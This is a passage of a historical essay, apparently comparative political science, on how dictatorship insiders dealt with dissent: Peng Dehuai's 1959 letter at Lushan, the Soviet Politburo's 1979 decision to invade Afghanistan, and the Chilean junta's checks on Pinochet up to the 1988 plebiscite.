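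Peng's letter opened with praise. Industrial and agricultural output had risen 48.4 percent in a year, he wrote, and the communes would free the peasants from poverty. He then listed what had gone wrong. The government had started too many construction projects at once. It had spent over 2 billion yuan subsidizing the iron and steel drive, and much of that money was wasted. Because harvest figures were inflated, everyone believed the food problem was solved, so officials turned to industry. Exaggeration had become so common that even the leaders could not find out the real situation. Peng blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism", by which he meant the wish to jump into communism in one stride, and wrote that political zeal could not replace economic laws. He said early successes had misled him too, and advised against looking for culprits.

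Even the word order of Peng's letter caused trouble. The party customarily wrote of "gains and losses", but the copies that delegates read put the losses of the steel drive first. Peng later blamed a copying error. Mao suspected that the order was deliberate, and the historian Jürgen Domes also took it as a deliberate slight.

Historians also disagree about the letter as a whole. Domes and Roderick MacFarquhar read it as an attack on Mao, while Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun think Peng was trying to persuade Mao to go further with corrections he had already begun. The second reading fits Peng's conduct better, because he addressed the letter to Mao alone. Mao then had it printed under the heading "Comrade Peng Dehuai's Statement of Opinions" and distributed to the whole conference. Peng asked for the copies back on 18 July, which suggests he knew some of his phrases were dangerous for a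 larger audience to read.

### A week of agreement

Delegates began discussing the letter on 17 July. Li Rui, a vice-minister and one of Mao's secretaries, kept notes. By his account, most delegates broadly agreed with Peng, though many objected to particular phrases, and only a few accepted or rejected the whole letter. Li sympathized with Peng and may have overestimated the support. But he also recorded that Zhou Enlai, the premier, saw nothing remarkable in the letter and thought writing it was normal procedure.

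The party had now summoned Huang Kecheng to Lushan, and he and Zhou Xiaozhou took Peng's side. On 21 July Zhang Wentian, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, made the economic case more thoroughly than Peng's letter had, in a long speech that Mao's supporters interrupted.

According to a biography of Mao by Alexander Pantsov and Steven Levine, the top leaders decided to punish Peng at a meeting as early as 16 July, which would make the week's debate a sham. Hinrichs doubts that this meeting took place. The biography lists Chen Yun, the party's leading economic planner, as present, but he was ill and never came to Lushan. The official chronologies of Mao and Zhou Enlai also do not record the meeting.

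### Mao's reply

Mao answered on 23 July. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), he admitted that he had proposed the steel target of 10.7 million tonnes, that the resulting chaos was "on a grand scale", and that he bore the main responsibility. He called himself a complete outsider in economic construction and invited anyone who disagreed to argue back. But he also named colleagues who shared the blame, and told waverers that they were only thirty kilometres from the rightists.

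Mao then said that China had about 700,000 production brigades, and that the state would collapse if newspapers reported an error by each of them. If nine out of ten things the party did were bad and the press published them all, he said, he would go to the countryside and lead the peasants to overthrow the government. If the army refused to follow him, he would raise another one, but he thought the army would follow.

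At Lushan, Mao threatened to desert his colleagues, whereas power-sharing theory expects insiders to make that threat against the ruler. He was telling them that no coalition could outvote him, as is true of the strongest rulers in Boix and Svolik's model. Peng ran the defence ministry, but he had not prepared to use troops, and nothing suggests that he could have counted on them against Mao.

That evening several critics met and complained that Mao was behaving as Stalin had in his last years and that collective leadership was over. The next morning two colleagues spent more than two hours urging Peng to think of the party's interests instead of his letter. He agreed to criticize himself, and later wrote that he had confessed to more than the facts supported. But he refused to admit to leading a "military club", his accusers' name for his supposed conspiracy.

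The Central Committee met at Lushan from 2 to 16 August and passed a resolution against an "anti-party clique" of Peng, Huang, Zhang Wentian and Zhou Xiaozhou. Li recalls in *No Dissent* that nobody had the courage to defend them. Lin Biao, another general, became defence minister. Peng technically kept his seat on the Central Committee, according to the introduction to *On Inner-Party Struggle*, a text Mao drafted that August. He spent most of his remaining years under virtual house arrest and died in 1974 after persecution in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's later campaign against much of the party leadership. The party cleared his name in 1978, around the time it began writing rules against one-man rule.

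### Why the others gave way

Mao's prestige is the most obvious explanation. Teiwes argues in *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao* that by 1957 Mao had led the party for nearly two decades with hardly a failure, and its elite was in awe of his judgment. Some stayed in awe even when he turned against them. *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?* (Torigian, 2026) recounts that Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing, voted in 1966 for the document that condemned him, and later said he had thought Mao was still right. But Mao's prestige was just as high on 17 July, when many delegates agreed with Peng Dehuai, as it was a week later. They changed sides after learning what Mao thought, so at least some were probably not convinced by Mao's arguments.

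They also knew that leaders could be punished for disagreeing with Mao. In 1958 he had blamed Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun for cautious economic policies that he himself had approved. Zhou lost his right to speak on the economy and came close to resigning, according to Teiwes. So the two leaders best qualified to confirm Peng's findings had already suffered for similar views.

Fear of splitting the party explains the reversal better. Peng himself later wrote that he backed down partly because communists abroad would suffer if the Central Committee under Mao lost prestige. Interrogators were demanding confessions when he wrote this, so he had reason to stress his loyalty. But MacFarquhar and Teiwes, who read the letter differently, both conclude that the leaders feared a rebuff to Mao would weaken the party and divide it into hostile factions. After Mao's speech, defending Peng meant risking a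 civil war for the sake of one minister. The leaders also had a more selfish worry, since nearly all of them had helped run the Leap and an inquiry into who was responsible could have implicated them.

The charge of plotting was superficially plausible. Peng had recently met Soviet leaders, and on 18 July Nikita Khrushchev publicly criticized communes, although he was speaking of Soviet ones in the 1920s. No evidence has emerged that the two men colluded. Historians treat the charge as a pretext, and Hinrichs writes that the leaders who approved the resolution knew this. *Re-Examining Theories on Factionalism in the Maoist Period* (*Modern China*, 2022) argues instead that Mao supplied a script of factional struggle, which solved the party's problem of acting together by giving everyone at Lushan a part to play, including the accused. Peng did not accept all of his part, since he refused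 to confess to the military club. But the accusation still let delegates who had agreed with him condemn him without claiming that his facts were wrong.

The free-riding argument, in which each insider waits for someone else to take the risk, fits only the later stage. At first several people did take the risk, and they were all purged. After 23 July a single defender would have achieved nothing unless many others joined at once. They would have had to arrange that in private, and Mao's supporters treated private talks among critics as proof of a clique. In Myerson's model, meetings help insiders to unite against a ruler who cheats them, but at Lushan they also helped Mao to identify who had agreed with Peng, because he received summaries of the group discussions.

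The free-riding explanation also assumes that the silent leaders wanted someone to overrule Mao, and there is little evidence that they did. Even Zhang Wentian told his secretary that toppling Mao at Lushan was an absurd idea. The critics wanted Mao to change his own policy. When he refused, they had no way to force him and no plan to try, no matter how many of the facts they shared.

### Reports and deaths after Lushan

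Mao now revived the Leap and began an extremely harsh campaign against rightists, which he promoted into the spring of 1960. Bernstein calls this wilful, because Mao had identified the danger himself in 1958. The campaign brought back the fear that had led officials to overwork peasants. It also gave them a new reason to hide shortages, since reporting one meant repeating the kind of criticism that had ruined the defence minister.

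In spring 1960 Mao again expressed concern about deaths but did not apply enough pressure to stop them. He acted decisively only that autumn. Teiwes concludes that Lushan greatly increased the loss of life, and that the party moved away from the Leap only when Mao took the initiative.

Estimates of the famine's death toll run from about 17 million to 45 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Facts and Details' *Great Famine of Maoist-Era China*. They differ because researchers make different assumptions about how many people would have died in normal years and how many deaths the official statistics missed. Brown gives 30 million for 1960 to 1962, or about one in twenty Chinese people. Hinrichs cites a range of 15 million to 46 million and settles on at least 35 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, who drew on newly opened party archives, estimates at least 45 million,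 including people who died of torture or exhaustion.

These totals cover deaths from every cause connected with the Leap, so they cannot show how many people would have lived if the leaders had listened to Peng. The central leaders also did not decide everything. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) used county records to challenge the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the central leadership, but he agrees that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths.

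The leaders' caution outlasted the worst of the famine. In January 1962 the party called some 7,000 officials to Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. Peng Zhen said at the meeting that Mao too had made mistakes. Historians long took this as a revolt, but Torigian sees it as obedience. Days earlier, Mao had complained that a report by Peng Zhen and Deng Xiaoping treated him like a saint, and had told them not to be afraid to discuss his shortcomings.

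### When a critic looks like a rival

At the same conference Liu Shaoqi, Mao's designated successor, explained why Peng Dehuai still deserved his punishment. Liu said that quite a few points in the letter were correct and that a Politburo member did nothing wrong by writing to the chairman. Peng's offence, according to Liu, was leading a clique with foreign connections and plotting to seize the party. Other comrades who had made similar criticisms of the steel drive and the canteens "had a right to say these things" because they had no such designs.

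Schoenhals and Stone (1990), who translated the passage in *More Edited Records*, point out that Liu had political reasons for the distinction: he wanted to keep Mao's support while bringing other critics of the Leap back into favour. His speech is therefore better evidence of which criticism the party would tolerate in 1962 than of what he believed in 1959. Even so, it shows how the same statement could be acceptable from one person and treasonous from another. A defence minister with a following in the army could plausibly be after Mao's job, so anything he said about grain or steel could raise that suspicion.

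An analyst without troops or followers is less exposed to accusations of plotting. Mao regularly received letters from colleagues criticizing the Great Leap Forward and did not treat them as plots. In his Lushan speech, he mocked investigators from the Academy of Sciences who had found no merit in the communal canteens. He placed them on the right and called their report one-sided, but did not accuse them of trying to seize power.

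Low rank did not reliably protect people, however, especially those close to a fallen insider. Li Rui commanded no troops and had no seat on the Politburo, but he had shared Peng's views and joined the critics' conversations. After Lushan he lost his post, and the party sent him to work in the countryside.

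## The Soviet Politburo and the invasion of Afghanistan, 1979

The Soviet leaders who succeeded Stalin proved that they could remove their top leader when they ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Mao's colleagues at Lushan had no such proven ability. Several of the men who ousted Khrushchev still sat on the Politburo in December 1979, when it approved an invasion of Afghanistan that the heads of the General Staff had advised against.

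### Collective leadership after Stalin

Collective leadership began to return while Stalin was still alive. As his health failed, he spent more time away from Moscow, and his colleagues went on meeting without him. Boix and Svolik report that they met 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952, with a fixed membership, agendas and committees. After Stalin died in March 1953, the Politburo, then known as the Presidium, adopted the same practices.

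In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev. They suspected that his attacks on Stalin's record and his growing habit of acting alone meant he was preparing to get rid of some of them. Khrushchev insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him, and the committee took his side and expelled his leading opponents. The plotters of October 1964 prepared better, first winning over the head of the KGB (the security and intelligence service) and enough of the Central Committee. Then they called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea and told him to step down. He retired on a pension. Leonid Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin premier.

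Brezhnev therefore owed his position to the threat of removal. By 1979 he was seriously ill, and the Politburo left much of its foreign policy to a few ministers.

### March 1979: the Politburo refuses to send troops

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978. In March 1979 soldiers in the western city of Herat joined an uprising, and the country's leader, Nur Mohammad Taraki, asked Moscow for help. The *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (Wilson Center, 1979) records the Politburo's discussions of his request on three consecutive days.

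Brezhnev stayed away on the first day. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said the Soviet Union must not lose Afghanistan under any circumstances. He had telephoned Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, that morning, and Amin had assured him the army was in control of everything. Two or three hours later, Soviet representatives reported that one regiment in Herat had fired on its own side and that part of another had joined the rebels. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, presented two plans for sending troops. Andrei Kirilenko, who chaired the meeting, asked whom the troops would fight and feared they would largely be fighting ordinary Afghans. Kosygin complained that both Afghan leaders were hiding the true situation, so the others asked him to telephone Taraki.

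Taraki told Kosygin that almost nobody supported the government and asked Moscow to send Soviet Tajiks, disguised in Afghan uniforms, to drive tanks. When Kosygin reported this on 18 March, the mood in the Politburo changed. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, argued that Afghanistan was not ready for socialism and that relying on Soviet bayonets there was "entirely inadmissible". Gromyko agreed, warning that an invasion would wreck détente, the thaw in relations with the West, and that the UN Charter did not allow Moscow to intervene in an internal conflict. Kirilenko admitted that just the day before, the group had leaned towards sending troops. On 19 March Brezhnev spoke for the first time and endorsed the refusal to send troops.

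Politburo members could compare reports from the embassy, the chief military adviser in Kabul and the KGB, along with their own conversations with the Afghans. This resembles what Jost calls an integrated system. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was also present on the last day.

Brezhnev agreed with the Politburo, so the debate does not show that it would have overruled him. He may even have shaped the result. A colleague had promised on the first evening to brief him, and Ustinov had consulted him by the next morning. In *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul*, Lyakhovskiy (2007) writes that Politburo members often found out Brezhnev's opinion in advance and tailored their own to it.

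### What the KGB reported, and who read it

In September 1979 Brezhnev received Taraki in Moscow and promised him support. Within days Amin seized power, and in October he had Taraki killed. Brezhnev's physician, Yevgeny Chazov, later recalled Brezhnev asking whether other countries could still believe his word. On 27 October, Amin spent forty minutes alone with the acting American chargé d'affaires, Archer Blood. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Soviet leaders feared that Amin would change sides as Anwar Sadat of Egypt had done.

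Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Boris Ponomarev, who ran the Central Committee's International Department, formed the commission that handled Afghan policy. At the end of October they still recommended working with Amin while watching him closely. They noted that he could not manage without Soviet aid, which gave Moscow some influence over him.

Over the next few weeks, Moscow replaced or ignored several of the people best placed to judge whether Amin's position was desperate. General Ivan Pavlovsky, who had spent two months with the Afghan army, told Ustinov by telephone that it was stable and could improve. Ustinov answered that Andropov and Gromyko had other information. When Pavlovsky returned on 3 November, Ustinov waited about two weeks to see him, then asked why he had visited Amin at all. The ambassador, Alexander Puzanov, came home after more than seven years in Kabul, and no leader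 asked for his views. Ustinov also recalled the chief military adviser. The National Security Archive notes that the KGB's representative, General Boris Ivanov, was the only senior Soviet official in Kabul to keep his post, perhaps because he favoured intervention and the others did not.

The purge of sceptics also had other causes. Amin had his own quarrel with Puzanov, who had sheltered four of Amin's opponents in the embassy, and he demanded the removal of another Soviet adviser. The army's opinion was partisan too. Far Outliers' *Soviet Reluctance to Invade Afghanistan, 1979* (2015) describes how the army and the KGB had come to favour different factions of the Afghan party. Many of Amin's officers had trained in the Soviet Union and worked well with Soviet soldiers, who were willing to tolerate him. The KGB wanted to replace him with Babrak Karmal, an exile from the rival faction. Poor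 personal relations between senior army and KGB officers made the disagreement worse.

In early December Andropov put the KGB's case to Brezhnev in a handwritten memo (*Andropov personal hand-written memo to Brezhnev*, 1979). *The Intervention in Afghanistan and the Fall of Détente* (Welch and Westad, 1996) records that Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, found the memo in the Kremlin archive and said it existed in a single copy, for Brezhnev alone. Andropov warned that Amin's mass repression had disorganized the army and the state, and that Amin might turn to the West. Karmal and another exile had a plan to overthrow Amin and were asking for help. Andropov thought two Soviet battalions in Kabul could provide that help, with a larger force on the border for emergencies.

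Moscow relied on at least two claims that needed checking. Andropov wrote that Amin was keeping his contacts with the American chargé secret, but the meeting with Blood had led the news in Kabul in both English and Dari. (In another translation of the memo, Andropov says only that Amin hid what they discussed, which was a fairer complaint.) Karmal was assuring Soviet leaders that much of the Afghan party and population supported him, but Lyakhovskiy concludes that he had little or no support. Byrne and Savranskaya (2012), in *Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan Was Not a Grand Design*, judge that Soviet intelligence exaggerated both the danger of American interference and the ease of changing the regime.

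Fewer people were now receiving the papers. The Central Committee's office had sent the record of Taraki's talks in Moscow on 20 March (Wilson Center digital archive) to every full and candidate member of the Politburo. A decision of 29 June went in full to ten people, including Kosygin and Kirilenko (Bukovsky Archive, *Do What in Afghanistan*, 2016). On 6 December the Politburo approved sending about 500 soldiers to Kabul in uniforms that would hide their nationality. The *Extract from CPSU CC Politburo Decision* (Wilson Center, 1979) lists five recipients: Brezhnev, Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist. The comparison is only suggestive, because the documents were of different kinds and a covert mission would probably have had a short distribution list anyway. Ogarkov himself had signed the proposal for the 500 men, which described them as guards for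 Amin's residence.

### The generals object

On 8 December Andropov and Ustinov argued for intervention at a small meeting in Brezhnev's office. *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU* (1995) lists the dangers they cited: American missiles in Afghanistan could threaten the space centre at Baikonur, and Pakistan might annex the north of Afghanistan or use Afghan uranium to build nuclear weapons. The participants ordered two plans, one for the KGB to remove Amin and one for troops to do it.

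Two days later Ustinov told Ogarkov to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 men. Ogarkov called the idea reckless and said the force was too small to stabilize the country. Ustinov replied, "Are you going to teach the Politburo?"

Ogarkov then took his case to Brezhnev's office, on either 10 or 11 December. He urged a political solution, said Afghans had always resisted foreign troops, and warned that an invasion would turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union. Andropov told him to stick to military matters and said, "You were invited here not so that we could hear your opinion". Andropov said Ogarkov's job was to write down the Politburo's instructions. Brezhnev then said they should support Andropov.

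Ogarkov also put his objections in a report, which he signed with Generals Sergei Akhromeyev, his first deputy, and Valentin Varennikov, the head of operations. By Varennikov's account, Ustinov read the report slowly, made notes in the margins and signed the first page. He handed it back, saying "this is for you, for the prosecutor", and told them the decision had already been made.

Much of this testimony comes from military men. Varennikov told the story of the meeting in Brezhnev's office years later, apparently at second hand, and versions differ on who was there. Lyakhovskiy, who recorded it, had served under Varennikov in Afghanistan. Both men had reason to show that the army opposed a war it went on to lose. But Kornienko (1994), in *When and Why the Decision to Send Troops [to Afghanistan] Was Made*, confirms that the three generals objected, mainly on professional grounds. Kornienko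 was a diplomat, Gromyko's deputy, and had no need to protect the generals' reputation. He reports that they cited the American failure in Vietnam and argued that the army could not control Afghanistan without weakening its forces in Europe and on the Chinese border. He adds that experts in the International Department also thought intervention a mistake but could not get a hearing.

Another dissenter, Major-General Vasily Zaplatin, was one of the KGB's rivals in Kabul, where he advised the Afghan army's political department. He flew home to brief Ustinov and told him on 12 December that the KGB was exaggerating the army's collapse. Ustinov showed him a KGB telegram describing the situation as nearly critical. Zaplatin said he would not have signed it, because he knew the KGB's sources and did not trust them. Ustinov replied that the telegram's authors answered for their reports with their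 heads, and that it was too late.

### A resolution about "A"

Kornienko writes that Brezhnev, Suslov, Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko made the final decision later on 12 December. Konstantin Chernenko, a party secretary close to Brezhnev, wrote out the resolution by hand so that not even the Kremlin's typists would see it. The resolution, which did not mention Afghanistan or troops, approved unspecified "measures" concerning the situation in "A" and put Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko in charge of them.

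The sheet names ten people as present besides Brezhnev, but the full group may never have met. Ponomarev, who is on the list, later said that nobody had asked his advice. Some members signed as late as 26 December, the day after the main force began crossing the border. Kosygin, who had led the arguments against intervention in March, was ill, and his signature is missing.

Lyakhovskiy suggests that the resolution at first covered only a plan to remove Amin with the Soviet forces already in Afghanistan, and that the leaders extended it orally when that plan failed. If so, some members may have approved a much smaller operation than the one that followed. On 27 December Soviet forces stormed Amin's palace, killed him and put Karmal in power. The war lasted until February 1989 and, according to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*, killed almost 15,000 Soviet soldiers.

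### Why the Politburo's power did not protect the advice

Power-sharing theory assumes that the ruler hides information the insiders need, but in December 1979 Brezhnev relied heavily on a few insiders for his own information. Andropov supplied him with intelligence, recommended how to respond and helped to silence the officer who disagreed. Ustinov was Ogarkov's superior and could stop the General Staff's objections from going any further. Other leaders also had news from Afghanistan. Gromyko received the embassy's reports, and Chazov wrote that hundreds of Soviet representatives, including party advisers, kept the leadership informed. But Kosygin and several other Politburo members do not appear in any account of the meeting in Brezhnev's office where Ogarkov and Andropov clashed.

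The power to remove Brezhnev was of little use against this arrangement. Anyone planning to repeat the coup of 1964 would have needed the support, or at least the neutrality, of the KGB and the army, which Andropov and Ustinov controlled. The other members also had little wish to remove him. Chazov wrote that a weak Brezhnev suited the leaders outside his inner group because they kept their posts under him.

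Premier Kosygin came closest to defending the generals. On 11 December he telephoned Ogarkov, asked what he thought of sending troops, and asked him to talk Ustinov out of it. As a full member of the Politburo, Kosygin had more standing to challenge Ustinov than Ogarkov, who was Ustinov's subordinate, but none of the accounts records whether Kosygin tried.

Secrecy does not excuse everyone who signed. The members could see that a few colleagues had decided without them. Boix and Svolik assume in their model that insiders will punish this kind of breach, but Lyakhovskiy thinks the members were afraid of losing their posts. By the time the last of them signed, refusing would have meant opposing an operation already under way.

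The generals suffered much less than Peng Dehuai had. Pavlovsky retired, but Ogarkov remained chief of the General Staff until 1984, when he received a lesser command. Akhromeyev, who had signed the written report but kept quiet when Ogarkov argued with Ustinov, became the minister's most trusted officer and succeeded Ogarkov. In 1979, however, the generals lacked access to the whole Politburo.

Sources disagree about how far the KGB controlled the decision. One participant in the 1995 conference that Welch and Westad transcribed denied that the service had played an outstanding role. Kornienko suspects that Ustinov, not Andropov, was the first to favour troops, and the National Security Archive notes that Ustinov insisted on a far larger force than the KGB's plan required. Kornienko also calls Andropov a "hostage of his own apparatus", misled by subordinates who overstated both the threat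 from Amin and Moscow's power to change things. Chazov remembered him as unusually tense that December, with moments of doubt, but very trusting of his sources. If Kornienko and Chazov are right, Andropov believed his agency's reports and used his position to keep others from testing them, rather than inventing evidence for a policy he had already chosen.

### Did the leaders understand the risk?

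Another reading is that Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko knew the risks and thought them worth taking. They had made many of the generals' arguments themselves in March. Ogarkov repeated the warnings to them in person, and Ustinov annotated the written version. Since March, Taraki's murder had turned Brezhnev against Amin, and relations with the West had deteriorated, so there was less détente to lose. American warships had also arrived in the Persian Gulf. According to Kornienko's reconstruction, Ustinov asked why Moscow should hesitate to act in a neighbouring country if Washington could do such things so far from home. Gromyko wrote years later that he still did not consider the decision a mistake.

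NATO's decision to station new missiles in Western Europe, which is often part of this explanation, can at most have removed a last hesitation. It came on 12 December, after Ustinov had ordered the army to prepare. Détente was also not quite finished. On 6 December the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Dobrynin that he expected the Senate to ratify the SALT II arms treaty in March 1980.

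This reading is convincing about the three ministers, who cannot have missed the warnings. But their judgment of the risk also depended on how likely Amin was to defect, how much support Karmal had and how soon the troops could leave. Leonid Zamyatin, a senior party official, recalled Ustinov's assurance that it would take three or four months at most. Pavlovsky, Puzanov and Zaplatin could have challenged the KGB on these questions before the whole Politburo. A full meeting might still have voted for war, since by Varennikov's account Suslov, Chernenko and Kirilenko all backed Andropov, but in March the Politburo had changed its mind overnight after a few telephone calls to Kabul.

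## The Chilean junta and the officials who contradicted Pinochet, 1973 to 1988

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected government of Salvador Allende, a socialist. The heads of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros (the national police) took power together as a junta, or ruling council. The army commander, General Augusto Pinochet, led the junta and governed for the next sixteen and a half years. Every member of the junta had an armed force of his own, whereas in Moscow the two ministers who controlled the KGB and the army had also controlled most of what Brezhnev heard about Afghanistan. Between 1977 and 1988 a comptroller, a court and finally one of the commanders contradicted Pinochet or his government, and all but the comptroller prevailed.

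### Four commanders and a rule of unanimity

Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that the Chilean junta remained a collective body throughout. In the usual account, Pinochet soon reduced it to a rubber stamp, took over the executive, and used promotions and retirements to clear the army of rivals. Barros held the usual view when he began his research, but gradually changed his mind as he worked through the regime's archives. Late in the project, a retired officer lent him verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings from 1973 to 1990. Barros writes that he would probably have made the same argument without them, but with considerably weaker support.

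The army, navy and air force had always been separate services whose commanders had no authority over one another, so the commanders soon needed rules for governing together. In 1974 and 1975 they agreed on a partial separation of powers. Pinochet became president and ran the executive, while the junta made the laws. Laws required the junta's unanimous approval, so any commander could block a bill.

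This veto would have had little effect if Pinochet could have done by decree whatever the junta refused to enact. The office of the Comptroller General, founded in 1927, could prevent this. Its lawyers checked government decrees before they took effect and could send back any that broke the law. If Pinochet wanted to go beyond existing law, he had to ask the junta for a new one, which the other commanders could refuse. Barros concludes that the Comptroller indirectly protected their share of power. A neutral check was useful to any commander who distrusted his colleagues, even if he did not care about legality for its own sake. The arrangement combined institutional and coercive enforcement, because the commanders who held the veto also had troops.

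The institutions that settled disputes within the junta did little for anyone outside it. Barros accepts that no institution could restrain the commanders when they agreed, and they agreed on arresting left-wing opponents. For the first months after the coup, the Comptroller's office registered decrees without examining them. In November 1974 the Comptroller, Héctor Humeres, exempted from review arrests, confiscations and expulsions made on national security grounds, reasoning that they were not "essential" matters. A human rights committee asked him in 1975 to reverse this. He waited two years and then did so only in part, as Jiménez (2021) recounts in *La posición de la Contraloría General de la República durante la dictadura*.

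### The Comptroller sends back a decree

Humeres had been Comptroller since 1968 and had welcomed the coup's leaders, but he and the government gradually fell out. In 1974 Pinochet wanted Humeres to raise his objections privately, and Humeres refused. The junta abolished a rule guaranteeing his office at least 0.39 percent of planned state spending. Because this changed the law, it should have needed the consent of all four commanders, including those the office indirectly protected.

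In 1977 the office found that Santiago's provincial treasurer had exceeded his powers in settlements with wealthy taxpayers, costing the state about $7 million. The treasurer spent three months in prison. Newspapers that supported the regime began to attack Humeres, and one editor called his office a giant octopus. Some of the government's economic advisers saw the office as a relic of the interventionist state they were dismantling. The government then cut its 1978 budget by 17 percent.

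On 5 December 1977 Humeres announced that he would retire on 1 January. Later that month he told a newspaper that he was not tired and was fit to keep working, and the press reported that he had blamed the budget cut.

That December the United Nations General Assembly condemned Chile for violating human rights. Pinochet responded by calling a "national consultation", a vote on whether Chileans supported him against foreign aggression. Two of the other commanders opposed the idea. The government sent the decree to Humeres on 27 December, and he returned it the next day with four objections. The constitution allowed plebiscites only in specified cases, and this was not one of them. The president could not ask voters about the government's legitimacy without the junta's approval. He could not make voting compulsory, and he had no budget for the vote.

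Humeres said that only a law could authorize the consultation. He knew that a law required the junta's unanimous consent and that its members were divided. If his ruling had stood, either of the dissenting commanders could have blocked the consultation by withholding consent. But their veto covered only legislation, not the choice of a Comptroller. Pinochet's advisers hurried through Humeres's retirement, and on 29 December the government named Sergio Fernández, Pinochet's labour minister, to succeed him.

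Fernández quickly approved a supposedly corrected decree. Even the pro-government press reported that it was identical to the first. The vote went ahead on 4 January 1978 without electoral rolls, which the junta had cancelled after the coup. About 75 percent of voters backed Pinochet, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Cabinet change in Santiago* (Press, 1978).

The government denied that it had punished Humeres. In its reply to United Nations investigators, it said that he had announced his retirement more than two weeks before Pinochet announced the vote, and insisted that it had accepted his objections (Gobierno de Chile, 1978). The dates are probably right, since newspapers reported his retirement on 6 and 7 December. The timing makes the episode a weaker test of the commanders' willingness to defend him, because he would have been gone before the vote in any case. The real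 contest was over his successor, and the rules gave the other commanders no part in choosing one.

Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, was one of the two who had opposed the consultation. Under a decree-law of 1976, junta members served until death, resignation or permanent disability, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*. In July 1978 Pinochet and the other two commanders declared Leigh unable to continue and removed him, and Fernando Matthei took over the air force. Leigh's command of his own service had given him a veto over laws, but it did not protect him when the other three united against him.

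### An electoral court for the plebiscite

Barros argues that Leigh's fall did not make Pinochet supreme, although it looks that way. Pinochet then tried to take both executive and legislative power, but the commanders of the navy and air force stopped him. Barros sees the constitution of 1980 as the compromise that ended this dispute. It kept the junta as it was and gave Pinochet another eight years as president. After that, the commanders would propose a candidate for the next term, and the public would vote yes or no. If the voters said no, Pinochet and the junta would stay for one more year, and an open election would follow.

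The constitution also created a Constitutional Tribunal, which had to review the most important laws before they took effect. In 1985 it examined a bill to set up an electoral court to certify results. Under the bill, the court would start work with the first congressional election, after the plebiscite, so no independent body would have certified the vote that mattered most to Pinochet.

The bill's drafters had a good legal argument, because one of the constitution's transitional clauses gave the same starting date. But on 24 September 1985 the Tribunal ruled that a literal reading would contradict Article 18, which required a public electoral system. It called certification by an electoral court "an essential and vital phase" of any vote and said that a plebiscite could hardly be legitimate without one. Fernández González (2022), in *Seis sentencias relevantes del Tribunal Constitucional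 de Chile sobre derechos políticos*, presents the ruling as a model of reading a constitution as a whole. He is a current member of the Tribunal and has some reason to admire its past work, but the result is not in doubt, since the junta published the law in November and the electoral court was in place for the plebiscite.

The commanders were probably more willing to accept this ruling because the vote was three years away. They had not chosen a candidate, and nobody knew who would win. Certification would make a victory more convincing and limit what any one of them could do after a defeat. By contrast, Humeres had tried to stop a vote Pinochet had publicly promised to hold within days.

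Later decisions allowed more people to take part in the vote and follow it. In April 1988 the Tribunal reviewed the law on voting and urged the junta to add rules guaranteeing both sides equal treatment in the press and on radio and television. The electoral registers had reopened, and *Marco jurídico-político del plebiscito de 1988* puts the number of registered voters at 6.5 million by the end of June. More than 7.5 million were registered by the time of the vote.

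### The night of 5 October 1988

The commanders had to agree unanimously on a candidate. If they could not, the National Security Council would choose one by majority vote, as *El plebiscito presidencial de 1988* explains. The heads of the navy, air force and police had said they preferred a civilian. Pinochet wanted the nomination, and the commanders gave it to him on 30 August, according to the encyclopedia article *1988 Chilean presidential referendum*.

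By late September the No campaign led in opinion polls. American intelligence agencies learned that people close to Pinochet planned to stage riots, declare an emergency and suspend the vote if he was losing. *Oscars* (Kornbluh 2013), a collection of declassified American documents, describes how the plan unfolded. On the evening of the vote, the government announced that Yes was winning and then stopped its hourly reports. It intended to call Pinochet's supporters into the streets to celebrate, provoke clashes with the opposition and bring in the army. But the Carabineros refused an order to lift their cordon against street demonstrations in the capital.

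The government also cut off the official results that the other junta members received through the army's network. For the rest of the evening they depended on the No campaign's figures, according to *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* (DIA, 1988), a report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The opposition had organized its own rapid count with money and training from the National Democratic Institute, an American organization. In Boix and Svolik's model, insiders need a body that shows them what the ruler is hiding, and that night the ruler's opponents filled this role.

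Admiral José Merino, the navy commander, was about to go to bed around midnight, but his colleagues insisted on seeing Pinochet. As Matthei arrived at the presidential palace, he told reporters that the No vote appeared to have won. He said this to limit what Pinochet could do next.

The meeting began at 1:05 in the morning. Pinochet was furious. He had prepared a document for the commanders to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Sergio Fernández, now interior minister, tried to argue that 43 percent of the vote was really a win. Matthei told Pinochet that he would under no circumstances agree, and that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Pinochet asked again, and Matthei refused again. Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros and Humberto Gordon, who held the army's seat on the junta and was Pinochet's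 own subordinate, also refused. The DIA report records no answer from Merino.

The DIA labelled this account unevaluated information, and part of it seems to have come from its hero, Matthei, who may have exaggerated how decisive his role was. However, a CIA informant separately described the street plan and the police's refusal, and Pinochet did accept the result.

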